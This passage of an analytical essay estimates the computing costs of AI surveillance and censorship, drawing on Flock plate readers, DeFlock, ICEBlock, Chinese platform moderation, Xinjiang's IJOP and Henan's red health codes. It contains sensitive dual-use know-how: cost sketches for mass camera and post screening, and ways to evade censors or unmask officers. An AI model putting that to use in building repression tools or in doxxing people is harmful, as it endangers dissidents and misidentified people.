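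The 1 percent is the weakest assumption here. A detector that passes on every frame with a person in it would send the large model most of the footage from a busy shop's opening hours. If detectors passed on 10 percent of all footage, the large model would cost $3.2 billion. To stay near 1 percent, someone has to decide in advance what the detectors should look for, such as a crowd, a particular coat or a banner. This is a poor way to discover unknown threats, but it suits a regime that already knows which public squares it worries about.

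### What faces, plates and descriptions each take

"Camera AI" covers several kinds of software that need very different amounts of computing power. The figures below are rough estimates based on the 8-billion-parameter model used above and a face-recognition system that turns each face into 512 numbers.

| Software | Operations per image | What it adds | What it needs besides chips |
|---|---|---|---|
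| Small detector | 9 billion | Where people and vehicles are | Little |
| Plate reader | Billions | The registration number of a vehicle | A close, steady view of the road |
| Face recognition | 25 billion per face, plus 350 billion to compare it with 340 million people | A name | Named photographs of everyone it should recognise |
| Large vision model | 16 trillion | An answer to a question in ordinary words | A data-centre GPU |

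A plate reader finds the number plate in an image and converts its characters to text, which a police computer can match against a list of wanted cars and the vehicle register. Face recognition turns a face into a list of numbers designed so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The computer then looks for the nearest match in a gallery of named faces. Comparing one face with every resident of the United States takes about a fiftieth of the computation that the large model uses on one frame, and at one byte per number the whole gallery would fit on a laptop. Face recognition is limited by the photographs, both the named ones in the gallery and those from the street, which are often blurred, tilted or dark. A larger gallery also produces more false alarms.

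A large vision model is more flexible than a face system because it can search from a written description, such as "a woman in a red coat handing out leaflets". A face system can't find her unless somebody has already built a detector for leaflets. The vision model needs about 16 trillion operations each time it runs.

China had built large central systems for the simpler tasks before any of these vision models existed. In November 2020 the New York Times reported on a cloud computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, that ran on Intel and Nvidia chips and processed surveillance video for the police. It could process more footage in a day than one person could watch in a year. Intel and Nvidia said they hadn't known of any misuse. The United States had put the centre's builder, Sugon, on its export blacklist in 2019, when the computer was already running.

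A year of round-the-clock footage per day is the output of only 365 cameras. The centre could presumably handle far more, since it ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. Two H100s could now run an 8-billion-parameter vision model on all 365 feeds at Dwarkesh's rate of one frame every ten seconds.

### Flock's network

Flock Safety, an American company, already sells a form of this surveillance that needs relatively little computing. It has more than 120,000 plate readers in 49 states, and Washington Examiner's *DeFlock started from one man's curiosity* (2026) describes deals with thousands of local governments. The cameras run on solar power and send their data over the mobile network, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US*, so they lack the electricity and the connection for heavy computing on the pole. The campaign site Stop Flock's *Articles & Evidence*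 lists a news report that a security audit in Dunwoody, Georgia, found Flock devices running Android 8, a phone operating system from 2017, which gives a hint about their processors.

For each passing vehicle, Flock's network records the plate, make and colour, along with dents, roof racks and bumper stickers. Common Dreams reports more than 20 billion scans a month, or about 5,500 a day for each camera. If Flock replaced its specialised software with a vision model costing 10 cents per million tokens, and each picture took 280 tokens, it would spend about $6.7 million a year and need around 115 H100s. According to Gioino, the company passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue in the first half of 2026. Compute for its core product could hardly exceed one or two percent of that.

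Police can search the database in ordinary language. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* advertises searches such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" across connected video feeds, including those that other agencies share. Developers commonly build such searches by having a model convert each picture into a list of numbers when it arrives, then convert the typed description into the same kind of list. Comparing the lists takes far less computation than running a vision model on every stored picture again. According to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, Flock stresses that its plate readers do not recognise faces. A search for clothing can still pick out a person without face recognition.

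Sometimes the searches work well. Gioino writes that after a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence had a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched a network of more than 70 Flock cameras, found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1, and got its plate number. They traced the man to New Hampshire in less than a week.

Police can run the same search on anyone. In May 2025, a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide search for a woman suspected of having had an abortion. Police in Florida arrested an officer who had looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times. The Washington Post has found at least 69 police officials accused, charged or convicted of misusing Flock's system or similar ones, according to the Washington Examiner. A lawsuit by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm,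 showed that the cameras had recorded one Virginia resident 526 times and another 849 times in four months, or about four and seven times a day.

Other uses seem closer to general suspicion. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, describes 1,200 search logs in which police pulled footage of people on foot and in cars under labels such as loitering. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objects that Flock has begun offering software that automatically picks out "suspicious" movement patterns. This software has to search everybody's records, so it needs more computing than looking up one plate, and it will produce as many false leads as a scan of every phone call. The extra computing is still small because a plate record is only a line of text.

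Contracts and law almost entirely determine what data Flock's customers may keep and for how long. In August 2026 the company cut its recommended retention period from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that cities could also block outside searches tied to immigration. Will Freeman, a software engineer who campaigns against the cameras, told the Washington Examiner that the changes were mostly symbolic. He said the seven-day period is only a default for new customers, and officers who misused the system had previously entered plausible case numbers. An inspector general found that one Los Angeles police contract lets Flock keep data for five years. At 200 bytes a record, five years of scans from the national network would take up about 240 terabytes and cost under $5,000 a month to store, so no one will delete them to save money.

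Lawmakers have started to limit how long police can keep camera records. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, reports that Missouri now makes police delete records after 30 days unless they belong to an active investigation. Wyoming legislators have considered a limit of three minutes. Under that limit, police could still get an alert when a wanted car passes, but they couldn't reconstruct where anybody had been last week, however much computing power they had.

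### Mapping the cameras

Freeman started DeFlock, a map of license plate readers, in October 2024 after noticing the cameras on a drive across the country. Volunteers report each camera's location and the direction it points. By August 20, 2026, the map had 133,607 readers, up from 76,000 in a February report by Michigan Public (2026). Flock's cameras made up 82 percent of the August total.

Will Freeman's camera map costs little to run. *Become a sponsor to Will Freeman*, an appeal for donations, lists monthly costs of $6 for a server and $2 for Amazon cloud services, plus a planned $40 for map images and a database. At an assumed 200 bytes per camera, the whole map is about 27 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The bills have probably grown, since traffic rose sixfold after the commentator Tucker Carlson talked about Flock. Even a hundred times the planned total would be under $5,000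 a month.

Freeman's main worry in that appeal was being sued. Flock Safety (2025) had sent him a letter demanding that he stop using the name DeFlock because, it said, the name damaged the company's trademark. Flock did not ask him to take down the camera locations, and said it had no objection to people sharing truthful information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, refused on his behalf and pointed out that trademark law exempts non-commercial use and criticism.

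Freeman had already protected the data by keeping the locations in OpenStreetMap, a public map that anyone can edit. He chose it, he explains in *Why we use OpenStreetMap*, so that the locations would survive if the site closed and anyone could set up a replacement. Volunteers there also catch vandalism. DeFlock has since released an app on Apple's and Google's stores, and by mid-2026 it had helped raise the number of people editing OpenStreetMap each month to a record, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki.

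The map has given local campaigns something to show their councils. Gioino cites a count of 82 terminated Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its Flock cameras. It is impossible to say how much DeFlock contributed to these decisions, and police scandals contributed a lot. Flock says it is adding customers ten times as fast as it loses them. Some councils object to the vendor more than to the technology. DeFlock The USA's *Fresno Keeps License Plate Cameras, Switches Vendors* (2026) reports that Fresno decided to keep using plate readers but buy them from another company.

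A map of cameras also doesn't show what the police do with the recordings, which matters most. To find that out, volunteers need the search logs, which they usually get through public-records requests. Reading 1,200 log entries with a 10-cent model would cost a fraction of a cent, but even a better model wouldn't help if a state stopped releasing the logs.

### Warning people about raids

ICEBlock, an iPhone app that Joshua Aaron launched in April 2025, let people report where they had seen ICE agents. It had more than 1.1 million users within six months, according to MediaPost's *ICEBlock Developer Sues Trump Admin Over Censorship*. If each user opened it five times a day and downloaded 20 kilobytes each time, the app would send about 3.3 terabytes a month, which would cost around $300 at typical cloud rates. Sorting the reports by place and time doesn't require AI.

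On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her office had demanded the app's removal, and Apple complied that day. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple, citing information from law enforcement, told Aaron it would block further downloads. People who already had the app could keep it, but Aaron lost the only practical way to reach most new iPhone users. Nearly a year later, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Apple said it had acted on safety concerns, including the administration's, after a fatal shooting at an ICE office in Dallas.

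Aaron sued the government in December 2025, and the EFF joined the case the following March. The government's lawyers replied that nobody had threatened Apple. Aaron's side pointed to Bondi's public boast and said that four officials had warned him he was under investigation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

The developer of another app, Eyes Up, has done better in court. The app archives footage of ICE activity, and its developer sued over the government's pressure on Apple and Meta. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports that a judge found the demands probably violated the First Amendment. The government settled in November 2026 and accepted a permanent injunction, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring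 app* (2026). The injunction bars officials from pressuring the companies over this app, but Apple can still reject an app for its own reasons. Thirteen months is also a long wait for users who need to know about a raid the same day.

### Naming masked officers

A regime's opponents should gain most from cheap AI in face recognition, because a single photograph can identify an officer. In September 2020, during mass protests in Belarus, Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian technologist living in Los Angeles, published a video demonstrating software that matched masked riot policemen with other photographs of them. At the time, opposition channels on the messaging app Telegram were publishing officers' names, mostly from leaks. That October, Telegram's founder said Apple had asked for three such channels to be taken down. Apple said it had wanted only the posts containing personal information removed.

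Computing power was not an obstacle even then. Processing a face takes 25 billion operations, which a current phone can do in a fraction of a second. In 2025 the American artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that compares a visitor's photograph of a Los Angeles police officer with more than 9,000 official portraits. The matching runs on the visitor's own device, so each extra search costs McDonald almost nothing.

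The portraits came from public-records requests, and ICE publishes no equivalent. ICE List, which the Irish activist Dominick Skinner runs from the Netherlands, tries to identify agents without them. Politico reported in August 2025 that its volunteers used AI to fill in the rest of a masked agent's face when at least 35 percent of it was visible, then searched for the result on PimEyes, a commercial face-search engine. Skinner said they had identified at least 20 officials. In January 2026 Meta began blocking links to the site on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Hosting the site abroad made it harder for American prosecutors to reach, but most of its intended audience was on Meta's platforms.

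The reconstruction is also unreliable, because the model invents whatever the mask covers. After an ICE agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis in January 2026, people circulated AI-made "unmasked" pictures of him, and some accused a man who had nothing to do with it. Reporters found the agent's real name through court records. ICE officers have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that can check a stranger's face against a government collection of around 200 million images. Skinner's volunteers could rent the same computing power cheaply, but they cannot get the photographs.

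## Censoring online posts in China

Online posts are easier for a government to access than footage from private cameras, because every post reaches the platform's servers before anyone else reads it. China leaves most of the censorship to the platforms. The national firewall blocks foreign sites, while domestic services such as WeChat (messaging), Weibo (short public posts) and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) check what their own users write, and the state holds them responsible for whatever they miss.

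The penalties for failing to censor posts can put a company out of business. In 2016 a letter telling Xi Jinping to step down appeared on a news site, and the authorities arrested the staff and suspended the business, according to the Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025). Platforms also want lively discussion, because it keeps users on the site. Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship* cites the social scientist Blake Miller, who found in Weibo's internal logs that platforms sometimes ignore censorship orders for that reason. Platforms want checks that are cheap, fast and just strict enough, so they run several layers.

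### Keyword lists

A keyword filter deletes or holds any post that contains a listed word. With a billion posts a day and up to 900 bytes of text in each, the software has to scan at most about 10 megabytes a second, which one ordinary processor can do. Newer lists also contain combinations of words. A moderator at a large search company, whose interview ChinaFile published in English, said that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive only when it appears with "Xinjiang".

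People used to get around keyword lists with homophones, characters that sound the same but look different. In 2015, posts that used homophones stayed up three times as long as similar posts that didn't. Batke and Edelson write that by 2021 Baidu, which runs the main Chinese search engine, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, were checking for homophones. Keyword lists still miss paraphrase and satire, and they catch many innocent posts that contain a listed word.

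The state rarely tells companies which words to block. Batke and Edelson think this is deliberate, since a platform could blame any gap in an official list for posts it failed to censor. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, checks the results. In 2020 it hired a research institute to build a system that posts illegal material on commercial platforms and records how they respond.

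### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from posts that censors have deleted or left alone, then scores new posts by how likely they are to be censored. Ze, Hu and Prodani tested this in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025), using 274,356 Weibo posts from 2012, of which 9,755 had disappeared. One model scored each post by its most suspicious word alone. Another was BERT, a small language model from 2018 with about 100 million parameters, which takes each word's context into account. Given one censored and one uncensored post, BERT scored the censored post higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the single-word model.

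On final yes-or-no decisions, though, BERT scored 0.733 and a simple model built on word statistics scored 0.744. The posts are also 14 years old. Still, reading in context takes so little computing power that a platform has no reason to skip it. Two or three H100s could run BERT over a billion 300-token posts a day, by the arithmetic used for cameras.

Classifiers also work on pictures. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025) describes a 2022 training manual for Douyin's censors, which warns that even "one banana and four apples in a line" could set off the algorithm because the arrangement resembles the man who faced a column of tanks in 1989. But classifiers need people to supply examples, and there are hardly any on the first day of a new scandal.

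### Large language models

A large language model can follow a written rule, so a censor can change what the model looks for by editing a sentence. But a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 185 H100s to read the same billion posts, roughly 80 times as many as BERT.

TikTok, which has the same owner as Douyin but operates outside China under different rules, has shown how to avoid most of that cost. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system that TikTok runs on live traffic. A simple program compares each new video with a bank of known bad ones and sends the 2.5 percent that look most like them to a vision model built on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, which judges each with a single yes or no. The system removed 41 percent more content than the old one and made fewer mistakes, at 1.5 percent of the cost of running the model on every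 video. Training took 20 hours on eight A100s, which is about $170 at the rents used earlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage still misses violations.

Chinese companies that build strong language models don't rely on them alone to censor. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked five Chinese chatbots 80 sensitive questions, in three versions each, in March 2025. All five services used old-fashioned filters outside the model. They filtered questions consistently but answers inconsistently, and some sent nearly complete answers to the user's computer before hiding them.

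### The dataset on an open server

The best-known evidence that China uses language models to sort what people publish is a leaked dataset that Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari found on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices reports that the dataset contains 133,000 items and takes up 300 gigabytes. China Media Project (2025), a research group, analysed part of it in March 2025. Each item the group describes pairs an article with the same instruction, which tells a model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. Many of the categories are mundane, such as sport and culture. The three with the highest priority cover military matters, social developments and current affairs, and the only example named under any category is Taiwan's political situation.

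The leak shows that somebody wrote a usable prompt and collected articles, mostly from 2024, to run it on. When China Media Project pasted the prompt into Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software can read. The leak doesn't show that any platform deleted a post because of the labels, and nobody has established who built the dataset or whether a regulator ordered it. The prompt's stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring", an industry that reports online discussion to officials and companies, and some of the articles are official announcements that no censor would remove. The builders may only have wanted labels for training a classifier that needs less computing power.

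The size is a poor guide to the scale of the operation. At an assumed 3,000 tokens per item, a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens would label all 133,000 items for about $40. The plain text of that many articles would fill a gigabyte or two, so most of the 300 gigabytes must be something else.

Products on sale are better evidence of everyday use. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, sell censorship tools to smaller firms. Tencent's tool checks text, images, sound and video. Baidu's tool runs on its Ernie models, and customers can install it on their own servers. Much of the detail comes from the sellers, so it shows what the tools are supposed to do, not how well they do it. But with these tools, a small forum that must censor its users no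 longer needs its own GPUs or engineers.

### Human reviewers

The Open Technology Fund estimates that Chinese companies posted more than 1.7 million job advertisements involving censorship between 2015 and 2022, although its software classified only 560,000 of them with high confidence. More than 3,000 staffing firms supplied reviewers to other companies. The study found no sign that advances in text or image analysis had affected hiring, but its data end just as capable language models arrived.

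Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies were still hiring reviewers, usually for ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month ($420 to $840). The companies wanted "political acumen" and a feel for the news. The job often included correcting the software's mistakes, so reviewers were training the system that might replace them. The sample shows that these jobs still exist, but not whether their number has fallen.

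According to Batke and Edelson, one worker told an interviewer that frontline reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves about three seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Reviewers add knowledge that the software lacks. The moderator in the ChinaFile interview noticed "egg hole" and "dan fried rice", jokes about the death of Mao Zedong's son in the Korean War, and reported them to his managers. Keywords that he reports go into the automatic filter.

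The clearest evidence from 2026 that newer models reduce this work comes from Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company wants them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would cut back on contractors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still write the policies and test the systems.

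There is less evidence about China. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Law (2026) writes that machines scan posts first, that people still decide the ambiguous cases, and that it is unclear whether AI has made censorship much cheaper overall. Chinese platforms could probably automate as much as Meta has, but they have less reason to, because their reviewers are cheap to employ and one missed post can put them out of business.

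### Quiet down-ranking

A platform can also leave a post up and show it to almost nobody. Since 2022 Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream values", and Ryan and colleagues describe platforms pushing risky posts down search results or burying them in comment threads. Lowering a post's rank takes almost no extra computing, because the platform already calculates a score for every post in the feed and can reduce it with one more multiplication. This method doesn't work on private chats, which have no feed.

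Douyin uses popularity to help decide which videos people review. A video that gains traction or matches a sensitive pattern may go through up to four levels of human checks, Xiao reports. A post that only ten people see may never be checked by a person. If one post in a thousand became popular enough to qualify, a billion posts a day would require a million checks, or work for 100 people at the pace above.

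Users often can't tell that censorship is happening. Weibo was hiding posts from everyone except their authors as early as 2012. Batke and Edelson caution that nobody has rigorously documented the hiding of entire accounts.

### What a billion posts a day costs

A billion posts a day is about one for each Chinese internet user. A small model could read them all for $30,000 a day, or $11 million a year, assuming 300 tokens per post, including a short instruction, and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. The same money would pay about 1,450 human reviewers at $630 a month, the middle of ASPI's pay range. If each reviewed 10,000 items a day, they would cover about 1 percent of the posts.

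| Posts a day | Model at $0.10 per million tokens | At $1 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1.1 million a year | $11 million | $110 million |
| 1 billion | $11 million | $110 million | $1.1 billion |
| 10 billion | $110 million | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |

Private messages would probably push the whole of China into the bottom row or past it.

ByteDance gives a rough idea of what a platform will pay for moderation. According to ChinaFile, it has more than 100,000 employees, and over 20 percent of them moderate content. At the same wage, 20,000 moderators cost about $150 million a year. On that budget, a model could read a billion posts a day only if it cost less than about $1.40 per million tokens. A frontier model at the assumed $10 would be far too expensive to run on every post.

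It comes much closer on the posts that people would otherwise read. A reviewer who works 22 days a month costs about 0.29 cents a post, roughly 95 times as much as the small model. A better model that settles a share $h$ of the doubtful posts saves money as long as its price per token stays below

$$p^* = \frac{h \times w}{t}$$

where $w$ is what a reviewer costs per post and $t$ is the number of tokens in a post. If the model settles every doubtful post, the limit is about $9.50 per million tokens. If it settles half, the share reported at Meta, the limit is about $4.80.

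Suppose the filters mark 2 percent of a billion posts a day as doubtful. Checking those 20 million takes about 2,800 reviewers, allowing for days off, and costs $21 million a year. A $1 model would read them for $2.2 million a year and, if it settled half, would save over $10 million in wages. A $10 model would cost $22 million, more than all the reviewers. If reviewers checked only 4,000 posts a day each, the break-even price would rise to about $24 for a model that settled everything.

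Long reasoning can make a model more expensive than a human reviewer. According to Ablove and colleagues, a million output tokens cost $2.19 from DeepSeek's R1 and $60 from OpenAI's o1 in early 2025. A model that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each decision would have cost 0.11 cents a post at the lower price. At the higher price it would have cost 3 cents, ten times as much as a reviewer. But comparing the model's price with wages ignores the damage from a missed post. A platform that fears closure might spend $22 million on having a model recheck doubtful posts, but it is unlikely to spend $1.1 billion on having one read every post.

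### Languages the market leaves out

The commercial tools work mainly in Chinese. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other large commercial models handle these groups' languages poorly because too few customers would pay for better models. Companies still advertise for reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan.

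The state is paying for language models that the market doesn't supply. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. Its stated aims include a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would monitor text, pictures and video. In June 2025 the city of Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan models, and that September the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto servers with Huawei chips. These plans and tenders don't show how well any of the models work. ASPI also mentions a 2025 DeepSeek service for a border city that can answer in Uyghur and Kazakh, so the gap in commercial models may already be narrowing.

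Running such models is cheap. If all 26 million people wrote five posts a day and each post took 900 tokens, processing every post would cost about $4 million a year with a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens. The token count is high because models split unfamiliar scripts into more pieces. People who can label text are scarce, and so is the text, though a state can take text from intercepted messages, as Unit 8200 reportedly did.

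### Satire, code words and moving red lines

A better model would catch more wordplay. A model trained on a wide range of text can recognize most of the old puns and often work out a new one from context, but it has more trouble when the meaning depends on the week's events. In 2022, for example, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect. The censor can give the model a daily briefing on new slang and banned topics. Including a 2,000-token briefing with every post would raise the cost of running the small model from $11 million to $84 million a year, though sellers often give large discounts on text that repeats from one request to the next.

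A briefing can't cover decisions that nobody has made yet, and Xiao reports that instructions to censors can change daily. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) reports that in May 2026, after a coal mine explosion in Shanxi killed 82 people, censors deleted articles that named officials. A month earlier, they would presumably have allowed most of those names. People inside the system also disagree about what to delete. The moderator in the ChinaFile interview saw nothing wrong with a post asking why Chiang Kai-shek hadn't assassinated Mao, but his managers made him delete it.

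The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that repression degrades the data used to train censorship models, because frightened people stop writing the posts the models need to learn from. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, found that 79 percent of respondents had encountered censorship at least once, and that they censored themselves more on political subjects. Yang's experiments, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), found that a censorship model became less accurate as past repression increased, and that it did worst in crises, when people say what they really think. More data did not easily fix this, but data from freer countries helped.

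Law doubts that foreign posts help much, because the slang is different. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that they don't teach the censors new code words. Today's language models learn from far more uncensored text than the systems Yang tested, so the problem has probably shrunk. It should still matter on the first day of a crisis, when nobody anywhere has written about the event.

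Even an excellent model needs a cut-off for deciding which posts to remove. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that a low cut-off removes harmless posts and annoys people, while a high one lets real dissent through, and argues that China swings between the two. HRIC gives an example of a low cut-off from June 2026, when ByteDance's chatbot Doubao refused to explain the English phrase "It's my duty", which a student cycling to Tiananmen Square in 1989 had said to the BBC. A better model would make fewer mistakes at any cut-off, but a platform that fears punishment may still set it low.

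Posters need almost no computing to evade this censorship. They can swap characters by hand or rewrite a post with a small model running on a phone. But readers have to understand the disguise, and by the time enough of them do, reviewers do too. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms, then disappeared, and WeChat users found that their private jokes about immortality were not delivered. To block these posts and messages, the censors probably needed only to add a few entries to a keyword list.

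Flooding the reviewers looks more promising on paper. Generating a million ambiguous posts of 100 tokens each would cost about $40, assuming a price of $0.40 per million output tokens, while checking them would take 100 reviewers a full day and cost nearly $2,900 in wages. But the posts would have to come from a great many accounts, which the platform can close. Reviewers can also delete posts without reading them first, as one of the internal memos that Xiao saw instructed: "Delete first. Review later."

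## Picking out dissidents in Xinjiang and across China

Picking out dissidents requires a state to judge people rather than just their posts, often before they have done anything, from whatever records it has. China has gone furthest with this in Xinjiang, a north-western region home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities held up to a million of them, by outside estimates, in what they called political education camps. They used a computer system to help choose whom to detain.

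### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Hundreds of people died in riots in Xinjiang in 2009. According to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), officials decided that the police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify the people they regarded as extremists. The officials set out to merge records from banks, railways and phone companies, which until then were in separate databases. By 2016 this effort had grown into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP).

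Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the best description of how the platform worked. The campaign group obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The platform drew on cameras, some with face recognition, and on "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It also took in checkpoint records, visitor logs, parcel deliveries, petrol purchases and electricity use. Officials visiting people's homes entered other details, down to the colour of a car and a person's height in centimetres.

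Much of the analysis seems to have been simple. If somebody drove a car registered to another person, or used more electricity than normal, the platform flagged them for officials to investigate. It treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch never saw the central system, so more elaborate software may have run there.

Checking rules like these takes very little compute. If each of Xinjiang's roughly 25 million residents generated 1,000 records a day, the system would have to check about 290,000 records a second, which a small cluster of ordinary servers can handle without a GPU. At 100 bytes a record, a year of data would fill about 900 terabytes, less than a tenth of the reported Israeli archive, and cost $18,000 a month to store. Recognising faces in the camera footage takes more compute, though far less than running a large vision model on it.

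Labour cost far more. Kang reports that Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door collecting names, fingerprints and face scans. If each cost $10,000 a year, the total would be about $1 billion a year. The authorities also sent 200,000 officials from other agencies and state companies to visit households and report on them.

### Orders to act on every flag

In 2019 ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, published leaked bulletins about the platform. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures. Police criminally detained 706 of them and sent 15,683 to "education and training", so two thirds had lost their freedom by the end of the week. Officials put another 2,096 under surveillance and could not yet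 detain 5,508.

The bulletin also lists what officials found when they checked the names: some people had moved away, some phones were registered to somebody else, and some people were using the identity papers of others, including the dead. Any of these could mean that the platform had the wrong person, but the committee called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered local officials to pursue them.

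Kang's interviews suggest that this attitude reached officers on the street. They heard that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct", although a former policeman who checked identity cards found that the cameras often misidentified people. Emails from Landasoft, whose software powered the platform, show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

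A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) found that officials had cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of the detainees, without alleging that any of those people had committed or planned violence. The platform flagged a woman whom the group calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch called the number, her sister answered.

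Xinjiang also ran a cascade, with officials doing the second stage. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) describes a search of 1,869,310 Uyghurs who had used Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app. The platform matched them against other records, such as past detentions and links to unauthorised imams, and narrowed the list to 40,557 people, or about 2 percent. Local officials had three days to check each person. Anyone they could not clear was to be detained for "concentrated training".

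### Turning a health code red

During the Covid pandemic, Chinese phones displayed a coloured health code. People with a green code could enter shops, stations and offices, while a red code could mean quarantine. This again took very little computing power. If 1.4 billion people had each scanned their way into five places a day, the servers would have looked up about 80,000 codes a second on average.

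People struggled to challenge the health codes' mistakes, such as quarantines caused by errors in phone networks' location data. The best-known abuse was the deliberate targeting of bank depositors in Henan province. In April 2022 several rural banks there froze withdrawals, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June their health codes turned red. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that one man's health code changed after he scanned a QR code for a Zhengzhou station exit, shared in a chat group. A woman who scanned the same QR code from her home in another city also got a red health code. Depositors who had travelled with relatives told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that their own health codes had changed but their relatives' had not.

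Investigators found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, only 446 of them in Zhengzhou. According to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, a city official from the Party's politics and law committee and another from its youth league made the decision, and three more people carried it out. The city punished all five. Sixth Tone reported that red codes kept appearing afterwards, and in July depositors protested anyway.

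The banks in Zhengzhou had customer lists, so officials didn't need a model to guess who might cause trouble, and the codes seem to have hit the intended people almost exactly. Xinjiang's platform was meant to find unknown opponents among millions of people, which is much harder.

### Ten threats in a million people

Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that even much better AI will fail at the harder task of picking out dissidents. Choosing whom to flag involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed threats as choosing which posts to delete, and they give three reasons why better technology cannot remove it. First, active dissidents are rare, so almost everyone a system flags will be innocent. Second, people adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Third, officials distort the data by hiding unrest when their superiors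 want calm and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

Their example of rarity is a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and a system that is 99 percent accurate. Take that to mean that it catches 99 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will catch all ten, or perhaps nine, and flag about 10,000 innocent people with them. In general, the chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

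$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of threats in the population, $s$ the share of threats that the system catches and $f$ the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Here the result is about one in 1,000. For half of the flagged people to be real threats, $f$ would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

The same formula explains why surveillance works much better on people the police already suspect. If they start with 1,000 associates of known organisers, ten of whom are threats, the same system flags about ten threats and ten innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this. They object to predictions about people the state has nothing on, and they consider identifying somebody already on file a different kind of task. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration.

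### Sending the flagged people to a better model

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true of a single screening with fixed accuracy, but a regime can screen people twice.

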